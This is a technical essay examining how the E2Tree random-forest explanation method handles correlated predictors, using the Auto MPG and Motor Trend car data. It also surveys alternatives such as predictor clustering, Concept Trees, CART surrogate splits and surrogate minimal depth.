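If one forest splits only on weight in pounds, and another makes otherwise identical cuts but uses weight in pounds for half of them and weight in kilograms for the other half, both forests have the same dissimilarity matrix D. A reader therefore can't tell from D alone that the second forest had two interchangeable predictors and the first had one. Associations among predictors that a forest never uses do not affect D.

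The dissimilarity matrix D has no row or column for any predictor. The package manual, *Explainable Ensemble Trees* (Aria and Gnasso, 2026), documents no function that reports an association between predictors. The package computes importance scores from the splits of the explanatory tree, so a predictor that the tree leaves out gets no importance, however often the forest used it.

Adding a redundant column also changes D. Suppose each stump in a forest splits on one of two unrelated predictors, X and Z, drawn at random. In the surrogate, a cut on either predictor leaves an average within-node dissimilarity of 0.25, so they tie. If we add an exact copy of X, two-thirds of the stumps split on X or its copy, so a cut on X leaves 0.17 and a cut on Z leaves 0.33. The surrogate would now split on X, although the copy added no information.

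D represents the forest accurately here, because the forest relies more on X than it did before X was copied. But a method that accounted for associations in the usual statistical sense would treat the copy as redundant. D includes the effect of the duplication without showing that duplication caused it.

The wording may be part of the trouble. In the revised paper, Gnasso writes that the matrix quantifies interactions among predictors, but interaction is different from correlation, and weight and displacement can be associated without interacting. The revised abstract's more modest claim, that E2Tree builds its tree from similarities between observations, is accurate.

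### Ties return when the tree grows

O does not depend on which copy of a predictor the forest used, but the explanatory tree has to show one predictor at every split. An exact copy of X₁ divides the observations as X₁ does, so the two get the same score. The program keeps whichever comes first in the column order, so reversing the columns can change the published explanation without changing the forest or D.

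When two predictors are highly correlated, splits on them reduce the dissimilarity by similar amounts, much as they achieve similar reductions in error in ordinary trees. Suppose that 70% of a forest's stumps split on X₁ and 30% on X₂, and that the two predictors have a correlation of 0.9. A cut on X₁ lowers the average dissimilarity from 0.5 to 0.07, and a cut on X₂ lowers it to 0.17, so X₂ achieves 77% of the reduction. For a tree fitted to the same forest's predictions, the figure is 76%, so growing the tree on the dissimilarity matrix D separates the two predictors no more clearly.

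The fidelity measures cannot detect the choice between correlated predictors either. In their paper on divergence measures, Aria and colleagues warn that a poorly reconstructed tree misleads readers about the importance of predictors. A well reconstructed tree can also mislead them, because swapping X₁ for an exact copy leaves every leaf unchanged, so Ô and the nLoI stay the same while a different predictor appears important.

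### The Auto MPG tree

The fuel-economy example has the kind of correlated predictors that cause this problem. In the 392 complete records of Auto MPG, displacement has a correlation of 0.95 with the number of cylinders, 0.93 with weight and 0.90 with horsepower. The explanatory tree for the 278 training cars splits first on displacement at 267 cubic inches, then splits the cars with smaller engines at 183. Neither the number of cylinders nor acceleration appears in the tree.

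Yet the two displacement cuts come close to sorting the cars by cylinders.

| Displacement (cubic inches) | Share of the 278 training cars | Cylinders | Share of all 398 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 267 | 25% | Eight | 26% |
| 184 to 267 | 19% | Six | 21% |
| 183 or less | 56% | Three, four or five | 53% |

The match is not exact, because a few of the smaller six- and eight-cylinder engines fall below the cuts. Displacement had an advantage in the search because it takes dozens of values, while cylinders offers only four possible cuts. A reader who sees only the tree would conclude that the forest ignores cylinders.

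The dissimilarity matrix almost certainly does not solve the problem of correlated predictors. The forest considered two of the seven predictors at each split. Cylinders is drawn with acceleration, model year or origin one time in seven, and none of those three predicts fuel economy nearly as well. In a forest of 500 trees, cylinders should therefore be the first split in about 71, and it may be the first split in others.

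Gnasso presents the omission as a benefit, arguing in the revised paper that readers have less to process because the explanatory tree uses only four of the seven predictors. That is true, but some of the reduction comes from leaving out a predictor that the forest uses and that resembles another.

The preprint and the revised paper show different trees for the same data. The training cars were evidently the same, because the tables agree on the size and average fuel economy of every node the two trees share.

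| | Preprint | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Forest's mean squared error | 8.10 | 7.95 |
| Leaves | 16 | 14 |
| First two cuts | Displacement at 267 and 183 | Displacement at 267 and 183 |
| Next cut among the 155 cars with the smallest engines | Weight at 2,074 pounds (42 and 113 cars) | Displacement at 108 cubic inches (76 and 79 cars) |
| Splits on horsepower | 2 | 1 |
| Predictors never used | Cylinders, acceleration | Cylinders, acceleration, origin |

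Displacement replaced weight at the third cut, and origin no longer appears in the tree. Gnasso does not explain the change. The forest's error differs, so the forest was new, and the program may have changed as well.

The replacement changed the groups as well as the splitting variable. Judging by the group sizes, the two cuts put at least 34 of the 155 cars on different sides. The displacement cut also separates fuel economy better, accounting for 9.2 of the variance among these cars, compared with 6.4 for the weight cut. CART would have chosen displacement, but the preprint's tree chose weight because it scored dissimilarities instead of fuel economy.

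One split in the preprint's tree makes more horsepower appear to improve fuel economy, contrary to common sense. Among 14 light cars from model years up to 1977, it separates three cars with at most 46 horsepower, which average 25.67 miles per gallon, from 11 more powerful cars, which average 30.00. Aria and colleagues list horsepower among both the negative and the positive effects that the tree reveals.

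The three cars are probably two Volkswagen Beetles and a 1971 Ford Pinto, which average 25.67 miles per gallon. The Beetles got 26 each and are the only cars in the Auto MPG file listed at 46 horsepower, its lowest value. The Pinto got 25 and is one of six cars with no recorded horsepower. It would land in this leaf if the analysts had filled the gaps with 46. That fits the summary table in Gnasso's thesis, because filling the gaps this way gives all 398 cars an average horsepower of 103.6 and a standard deviation of 38.86, the same figures as in the table.

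The apparent benefit of horsepower thus seems to rest on two Beetles and a missing value. The revised tree no longer has that split, and its only split on horsepower shows the opposite effect. The 31 cars with at most 105 horsepower average 29.55 miles per gallon, while the five more powerful ones average 25.38. The revised text still calls the effect of horsepower "more nuanced" and suggests that some configurations deliver power without much loss of economy, but no split on horsepower in the revised tree supports that.

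Gnasso also uses the tree to recommend smaller displacement and lower weight for better efficiency. But the tree does not separate displacement from the number of cylinders, or from much else that accompanies a large engine, so it gives no reason to single out displacement.

The reported fidelity scores do not show whether the dissimilarity matrix solves the problem of correlated predictors, because the preprint's Fowlkes-Mallows index and the Mantel test that replaces it in the revised paper (z = 190.2, p < 0.001) both compare groups of cars. A tree that first split on cylinders would have formed nearly the same groups and scored about as well.

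### The best reply for the method

A defender of E2Tree could say that its purpose is to show which observations the forest treats alike, and that a split on either of two copies of a predictor does this correctly. "Cars with engines above 267 cubic inches" and "cars with eight cylinders" are nearly the same description of a group of cars. The Auto MPG results partly support this defence, since the first two cuts stayed the same when the forest changed.

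The defence works as long as the predictors stay correlated. The revised tree sends any car from after model year 1977 with an engine of at most 97 cubic inches to a leaf that predicts 36.9 miles per gallon, and no split on that path uses weight. A heavy car with a very small engine would therefore get the same prediction as a light one. In the forest, the trees that split on weight would group it with heavy cars and lower its prediction. The training data contain hardly any such cars, so the mismatch would not show up in a fidelity score.

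An analyst could also look up the runner-up at each split, because the program stores one on a different predictor. However, the April 2025 version of *R/e2tree.R* stores the wrong score for some runners-up. The program finds the runner-up in a list from which it has removed the winning predictor's splits, then uses the runner-up's position in that shortened list to look up its score in the full one. The stored name is right, but if the runner-up's column comes after the winner's, the stored score belongs to some other split. An analyst who used these scores to judge how close the two splits were could be badly misled. CRAN's change log up to version 1.2.0 lists no correction.

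Even a correct runner-up would come from comparing splits, not from D itself. It would also be only one predictor, and in a group of four related measures, several may be nearly as good as the one chosen.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The papers that introduced and extended E2Tree illustrate it with real datasets, where nobody knows which predictors matter or how much the forest should use each one. Aria and colleagues' simulations for the nLoI had no predictors, so they could not vary the correlation between them. Mairhöfer and colleagues left E2Tree out of their comparison of twelve methods.

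A suitable experiment would be easy to run. Each dataset could have 1,000 observations and ten predictors, with an outcome equal to X₁ + X₃ plus noise. X₂ would have no effect of its own, and its correlation with X₁ would be 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 1, depending on the dataset. The other seven predictors would be irrelevant. After training a forest, the analyst would grow an E2Tree and, for comparison, a CART tree with the same number of leaves, fitted to the forest's predictions. Including a representative tree chosen by the shared-leaf distance would show whether comparing groups is enough without D.

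For every forest, the analyst would then make one change at a time and grow the trees again:

- reverse the order of the columns, keeping the forest the same;
- train a new forest on the same data with another random seed;
- add an exact copy of X₁ and train again;
- draw a new dataset with the same correlation.

Three results matter most. The first is how often each tree uses X₂, compared with the share of the forest's splits that use it. The second is how often the predictor in the first split changes, along with the Rand index between the old and new groupings, which shows whether the groups also changed. The third is how well each tree matches the forest on test rows where X₁ and X₂ disagree but still take realistic values.

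The claim would gain support if, at correlations between about 0.5 and 0.95, E2Tree's use of X₂ followed the forest's use of it more closely than the CART tree's did. If both trees left X₂ out equally often, D would have added no information about the association. At a correlation of 1, the result follows from the arithmetic, because E2Tree's choice between X₁ and X₂ depends on the order of the columns. The calculations above suggest that at high correlations the groups would stay much the same while the variables named in the splits changed, but nobody has published a test of that with real forests.

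To detect a difference between rates of 50% and 60% reliably, the experiment needs about 390 repetitions per method, or fewer if all the methods use the same forests. A desktop computer could finish the whole experiment in a few days at most. Gnasso calculated D for the 354 Boston training districts in 0.57 seconds. If the time grows with the square of the number of observations, 1,000 observations take under five seconds, and 400 repetitions at six correlations take about three hours. Retraining the forests would multiply that a few times, and growing the trees would add more.

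## Grouping correlated predictors and showing the substitutes for a split

An analyst who suspects that predictors are correlated can show this by treating them as a group when growing the surrogate. Alternatively, the analyst can grow the tree as usual and list, beside each split, the other predictors that would have divided the observations in nearly the same way.

### Clustering the predictors first

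The first step in clustering predictors is to convert the correlation r between each pair to a dissimilarity, 1 − |r|. The resulting matrix compares predictors, whereas E2Tree's D compares observations. The absolute value makes a correlation of −0.95 count as close, since a split works just as well on a predictor that runs in the opposite direction. Hierarchical clustering then starts with each predictor in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two groups are closer than a chosen threshold.

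The grouping depends on the cut-off and on the linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses their closest members and complete linkage uses their furthest. In Auto MPG, displacement has a correlation of 0.951 with cylinders, 0.933 with weight and 0.897 with horsepower. The correlation is 0.898 between cylinders and weight, 0.865 between weight and horsepower, and 0.843 between cylinders and horsepower.

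| Lowest correlation for a merge | Single linkage | Complete linkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Displacement, cylinders and weight; horsepower alone | Displacement and cylinders; weight alone; horsepower alone |
| 0.85 | All four together | Displacement, cylinders and weight; horsepower alone |
| 0.80 | All four together | All four together |

With complete linkage and a cut-off of 0.90, weight stays out of the first group because its lowest correlation with a member of that group, 0.898, is just below the cut-off. A slightly different sample of cars could put weight in the group.

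Single linkage has the opposite weakness, because it can chain together predictors that have little in common. Two predictors that each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third may have a correlation of only 0.62 with each other. The documentation of Feature-engine, a Python library, gives a similar warning about its selection tool, which picks one predictor and groups it with others that correlate with it. Depending on the settings, the tool starts each group with the predictor that has the highest variance, the most distinct values or the fewest missing values, or with the first in alphabetical order.

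After clustering, the analyst either keeps one predictor per group or replaces the group with a summary, such as the average of its standardised members. Doing this before training changes the forest that the surrogate explains. Doing it only for the surrogate leaves the forest unchanged but limits the surrogate's fidelity. If the forest averages X₁ and X₂, which have correlation ρ, a surrogate that can use only X₁ has an R² of at most (1 + ρ)/2, however many leaves it has. This limit is 0.95 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.85 when ρ is 0.7.

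A surrogate that splits on the average of X₁ and X₂ does not have this limit, and with four leaves it reaches 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a tree on X₁ alone. However, the reader has to interpret splits on a combined score instead of on pounds or cubic inches.

A summary also hides the difference between a group's members. For total and non-HDL cholesterol, that difference is HDL cholesterol, which doctors interpret separately. If a forest used both columns to work out HDL, a surrogate given only their average would miss most of that. The clustering would not reveal this, because it doesn't use the outcome or the forest.

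### One concept per split

Concept Trees keep all the predictors but let each split use only one group of them. Renard and colleagues call these groups concepts and either take them from experts or form them automatically. In the automatic version, a predictor joins a group if its correlation with every member is at least 0.9 in absolute value. The procedure handles predictors one at a time, so their order can matter. In the Auto MPG data, displacement is grouped with either cylinders or weight, whichever comes first, and the other is left out of the group.

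Each split is an "m-of-n" rule borrowed from Trepan. A 2-of-3 rule has three conditions and sends an observation one way if at least two are true, so one unusual measurement does not decide by itself where the observation goes. For cars, the conditions might be displacement above 267 cubic inches, weight above 3,490 pounds and horsepower above 136. The Ferrari Dino in the *Motor Trend* data has 175 horsepower but a small engine and a light body, so it goes with the small cars. The Ford Pantera weighs only 3,170 pounds but meets the other two conditions, so it goes with the big cars.

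At every node, the algorithm builds the best rule within each concept and keeps the one with the largest information gain, a measure of how much a split reduces the mixture of classes. Renard and colleagues tested the method on FRED-MD, a database of 134 monthly indicators of the US economy over more than 700 months. A forest of 200 trees predicted, with 82% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation, whether the unemployment rate would fall. The surrogates had at most ten nodes. The expert version used the eight categories in the database's documentation, such as the labour market, housing and prices.

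The table gives each surrogate's fidelity, followed by its accuracy.

| Most questions per node | Trepan | Concept Tree, expert groups | Concept Tree, correlation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% / 75% | 65% / 63% | 71% / 68% |
| 3 | 72% / 68% | 76% / 69% | 75% / 72% |
| 5 | 71% / 67% | 73% / 71% | 71% / 70% |

The standard deviations across folds were 2 to 9 percentage points for fidelity and 4 to 11 for accuracy, so most of the gaps could be due to chance. Renard and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and conclude only that Concept Trees do about as well as Trepan.

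The likely cause of the nine-point deficit in the top row is the rule that a path may use each concept only once, which Renard and colleagues describe as probably too severe. With eight expert groups, a path that has used the labour market group cannot use it again, although that group matters most for unemployment. Limiting each node to one concept does not explain the deficit, because the nodes in this row contain only one question each, and every question belongs to some concept.

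The argument for Concept Trees is that they are easier to read. In the Trepan tree, eight of the nine variables in the top three nodes belonged to the labour market, but the tree did not indicate this. One branch used the growth of civilian employment and the other the growth of total nonfarm employment, which the automatic grouping showed to be near-duplicates. The evidence that readers find Concept Trees clearer is the judgement of economic experts, not a test of readers' understanding.

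An expert's concept can also be much broader than a set of near-identical predictors. "Labour market" covers both the size of the labour force and the unemployment rate, which need not move together. A node with that label shows which group the tree split on, but not which predictors in the group could replace one another.

### Substitute splits

Listing substitutes is an older idea, from the authors of CART, who wanted trees to handle missing values. If a node asks about a car's displacement and nobody recorded it, the tree can ask about weight instead. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) describes the procedure:

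1. Choose the split as usual and note which side each observation goes to.
2. For each of the other predictors, find the single cut that best reproduces those sides.
3. Rank the predictors by how well their cuts do.
4. Stop the list where a cut does worse than sending everything to the larger side.

The usual score is the adjusted agreement:

adj = (n_agree − n_major) / (n_total − n_major)

Here n_total is the number of observations in the node, n_agree is the number that the substitute sends to the same side as the original split, and n_major is the number on the larger side of the original split. Suppose a split sends 40 of 100 observations left and 60 right, and a cut on another predictor agrees with it on 90. The blind rule of sending every observation right would agree on 60, so the score is (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75. This means the substitute avoids 30 of the blind rule's 40 mistakes.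 A perfect substitute scores 1. If only five of 100 observations went left, a substitute that agreed on 95 would score 0, because the blind rule would also agree on 95.

A substitute divides the observations in much the same way as the chosen predictor, which reveals that the two overlap. The runner-up, the predictor with the second-best split, doesn't reveal overlap because it may predict the outcome nearly as well while dividing the observations in a completely different way, as two unrelated causes of the same outcome would.

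CART's original measure of importance also used substitutes. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that it credits a predictor, at every node, with the reduction in impurity that its best substitute split would achieve. In the earlier example, where X₂ has no effect of its own but a correlation of 0.9 with X₁, a tree that splits once on X₁ would give X₂ 81% as much credit as X₁. This removes the masking, but for some purposes it gives X₂ too much credit, since X₂ would get the same credit even if the forest had never split on it.

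*Mind the Missing Split* (2026) stores substitute splits with a forest's trees so that a site that lacks some predictor can still use the trees. This works only as far as the predictors are related in the same way there as at the site where the forest was trained.

### Averaging substitutes over a forest

*Surrogate minimal depth as an importance measure for variables in random forests* (Seifert, Gundlach and Szymczak, 2019) uses substitutes to measure relations between predictors. For predictors X_i and X_j, the method averages the adjusted agreement of the substitute on X_j over every node in the forest that splits on X_i. A node where X_j is not among the best s substitutes counts as zero. For example, if X_j scores 0.75 and 0.60 at two nodes and is not among the substitutes at a third, the mean adjusted agreement is 0.45.

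For normally distributed predictors with correlation ρ, an original split at the median and a large sample, the adjusted agreement is 2 arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 0.71 at a correlation of 0.9, 0.41 at 0.6 and 0.19 at 0.3. If the original split instead separates the top 10% of observations from the rest, the adjusted agreement at a correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.40, because a larger part of the small group lies close to the boundary. Two pairs of predictors with the same correlation can therefore have different adjusted agreement if the forest splits them in different places.

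Seifert and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data with 100 observations and 1,000 predictors. The outcome was the sum of X₁ to X₆ plus a little noise, and X₇ to X₉ had no effect. X₁ and X₇ were each correlated with ten other predictors at 0.9, X₂ and X₈ at 0.6, and X₃ and X₉ at 0.3. They report that their method reconstructed these patterns and found more of the causal predictors than existing methods did, and that its lists of selected predictors were equally stable.

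The guide to the R package *RFSurrogates* works through a dataset with 200 predictors, some of them correlated. It first ranks predictors by minimal depth, the average level at which a predictor makes its first split in the forest's trees. This finds X₂ to X₆ but misses X₁, which has just as strong an effect but shares its splits with ten near-copies. A standard importance score is also much lower for X₁ (1.07) than for the other five (13 to 27). Surrogate minimal depth instead uses the level at which a predictor first appears as either a split or a substitute. With ten substitutes per split, it finds all six causal predictors (X₁ to X₆), all ten near-copies of X₁ and two of X₂'s, and no irrelevant predictors.

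The mean adjusted agreement then correctly identifies the ten companions of X₁. It also identifies the ten companions of X₇, although X₇ is unrelated to the outcome. *Understanding complex analytical data by a supervised correlation coefficient* (Seifert, 2026) argues that the measure reflects how predictors are jointly associated with the outcome, because it comes from a forest trained on that outcome. The X₇ result suggests a narrower interpretation. The outcome determines where the forest splits, but the formula uses only which side of each split the observations go to. A forest that occasionally splits on an irrelevant predictor will therefore still yield good substitutes for it.

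Even so, the measure can be used in place of 1 − |r| for clustering, and Seifert reviews applications that group predictors this way. In data on where asparagus was grown, gallium and barium gave nearly identical information about origin. In data on truffles, one signal could have come from either trehalose, a sugar, or proline, an amino acid. It was closely related to another signal that only trehalose produces, so Seifert attributes most of its information to trehalose. Ordinary correlations might have shown the same thing, but the review does not compare the two methods.

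Voges, Jarren and Seifert (2023), in *Exploitation of surrogate variables in random forests for unbiased analysis*, found that mean adjusted agreement is biased when predictors have many categories. In their simulation of ten unrelated predictors with different numbers of categories, it was about 0.4 between the predictor with 20 categories and the one with two, because a predictor with many categories has many chances to match a split by luck. Their correction shuffles every predictor, trains a second forest on the shuffled data, and subtracts the agreement found there. The corrected values centred on zero for unrelated predictors, although they varied more for some pairs than for others.

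Voges and colleagues also repeated the 1,000-predictor simulation. With five to 20 substitutes per split, surrogate minimal depth selected X₇ and X₈ in nearly every run. A group of eleven related columns appears early in many trees, at least as substitutes, whether or not it affects the outcome. A corrected importance score, which adds a share of related predictors' importance to each predictor's own, selected irrelevant predictors much less often.

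The number of substitutes to keep is still a matter of judgement. The package guide recommends about 1% of the predictors for larger datasets, and Voges and colleagues recommend 1 to 2%. Seifert (2026) recommends 5%, with more for datasets that have few predictors.

*Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (2017) quotes an objection to using substitutes in forests, which is that finding them for thousands of nodes is slow and that the few predictors drawn at a node may include no reasonable substitute. In a simulation with 12,592 genes, for example, the corrected importance score of Voges and colleagues took 22 to 66 minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the ordinary one. Neither problem applies to a single surrogate tree, which has only a few splits and considers every predictor at each of them. R's rpart package, which is commonly used to grow such trees, finds substitutes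 automatically.

### Refitting the surrogate many times

Refitting shows how consistently the surrogate splits first on the same predictor. The analyst draws a bootstrap sample of the training data, trains a new forest, fits a new surrogate with the same settings, and records the predictor at the first split. After 100 repetitions, the tally might be 62 for displacement, 30 for weight and eight for cylinders. With that many repetitions, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough for a rough estimate.

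Substitutes for lower splits are harder to count, because trees that start with different splits have no matching nodes further down. One solution is to keep the published tree's upper splits fixed, send each new sample down to the node in question, and record which predictor would be chosen there.

The analyst also has to decide which steps to repeat. Drawing new rows for the surrogate but keeping the same forest measures only the noise in fitting the surrogate, while retraining the forest adds the forest's own instability. Zhou and colleagues address the fitting noise in their approximation trees by drawing more rows from the forest until one split reliably beats the others.

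They compared these trees on eight real datasets with surrogates fitted to a fixed number of artificial rows, nine times the size of the training data. They ran each method 100 times on the same forest. The fixed-size method produced between 70 and 100 different trees per dataset, while the approximation-tree method produced between 4 and 41. The most common approximation tree appeared 86 times for data on climate-model crashes, 69 times for breast cancer, 18 times for red wine and 13 times for car ratings. The two methods agreed with the forest about equally often, so a fidelity score would not have shown the difference in stability.

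These trees have up to 31 splits, and if each of the 31 had an independent 10% chance of changing, only 4% of repetitions would reproduce the whole tree. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) reports that approximation trees of depth three did not settle on a stable structure for breast cancer data. It suggests that the method controls errors poorly because each split depends on the ones above it. Overlap between predictors could also contribute. The 30 predictors in the breast cancer data of Zhou and colleagues include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei.

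Correlation weakens the method in two ways. First, the method needs many more rows to settle near-ties. In the earlier forest that learned 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂, the cut on X₂ fell 8% short of the cut on X₁. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, it falls only 2% short, and the method needs about 15 times as many rows to tell the two cuts apart. With equal weights, no number of rows is enough.

The other weakness appears when the method succeeds in producing a stable surrogate. For 0.7X₁ + 0.3X₂, that surrogate splits on X₁ every time, so a tally would show 100 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, although the forest gives X₂ nearly a third of the weight. A tally on a fixed forest therefore measures how repeatable the choice is, not how much the forest uses each predictor. A close second like X₂ is more likely to be chosen if the analyst retrains the forest on a new sample each time.

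### Labelling a tree with its substitutes

The 32 *Motor Trend* cars can illustrate a labelled tree. Suppose a surrogate splits first on displacement at 267 cubic inches and then splits the cars with smaller engines by weight at 2,260 pounds. Its three leaves contain 14 cars that average 15.1 miles per gallon, 12 that average 20.9 and six that average 30.1. The substitutes for each split and their adjusted agreements can be calculated from the cars' published measurements.

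| Split | Cars (yes / no) | Substitutes, with adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement above 267? | 14 / 18 | Eight cylinders (1.00); horsepower above 136 (0.93); weight above 3,490 lb (0.79) |
| If not: weight at most 2,260 lb? | 6 / 12 | Displacement at most 100 (0.83); horsepower at most 92 (0.67); four cylinders (0.17) |

The horsepower cut at the first split puts 31 of the 32 cars on the correct side, misplacing only the Ferrari Dino, so its score is (31 − 18)/(32 − 18), or 0.93. The first question could equally have been whether the car has eight cylinders, but a reader could not tell that without the label. At the second split, a cut on displacement misplaces only the Porsche 914-2, which has a larger engine than the other five light cars.

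Substitutes also change from node to node. The number of cylinders is a perfect substitute at the first split but nearly useless at the second, where five of the 12 heavier cars also have four cylinders. A single correlation for the whole dataset would not show this difference.

The scores are computed only from the cars' measurements, so a predictor can score well as a substitute even if the forest hardly uses it. Printing each predictor's share of the forest's splits beside its score would show which substitutes the forest rarely uses.
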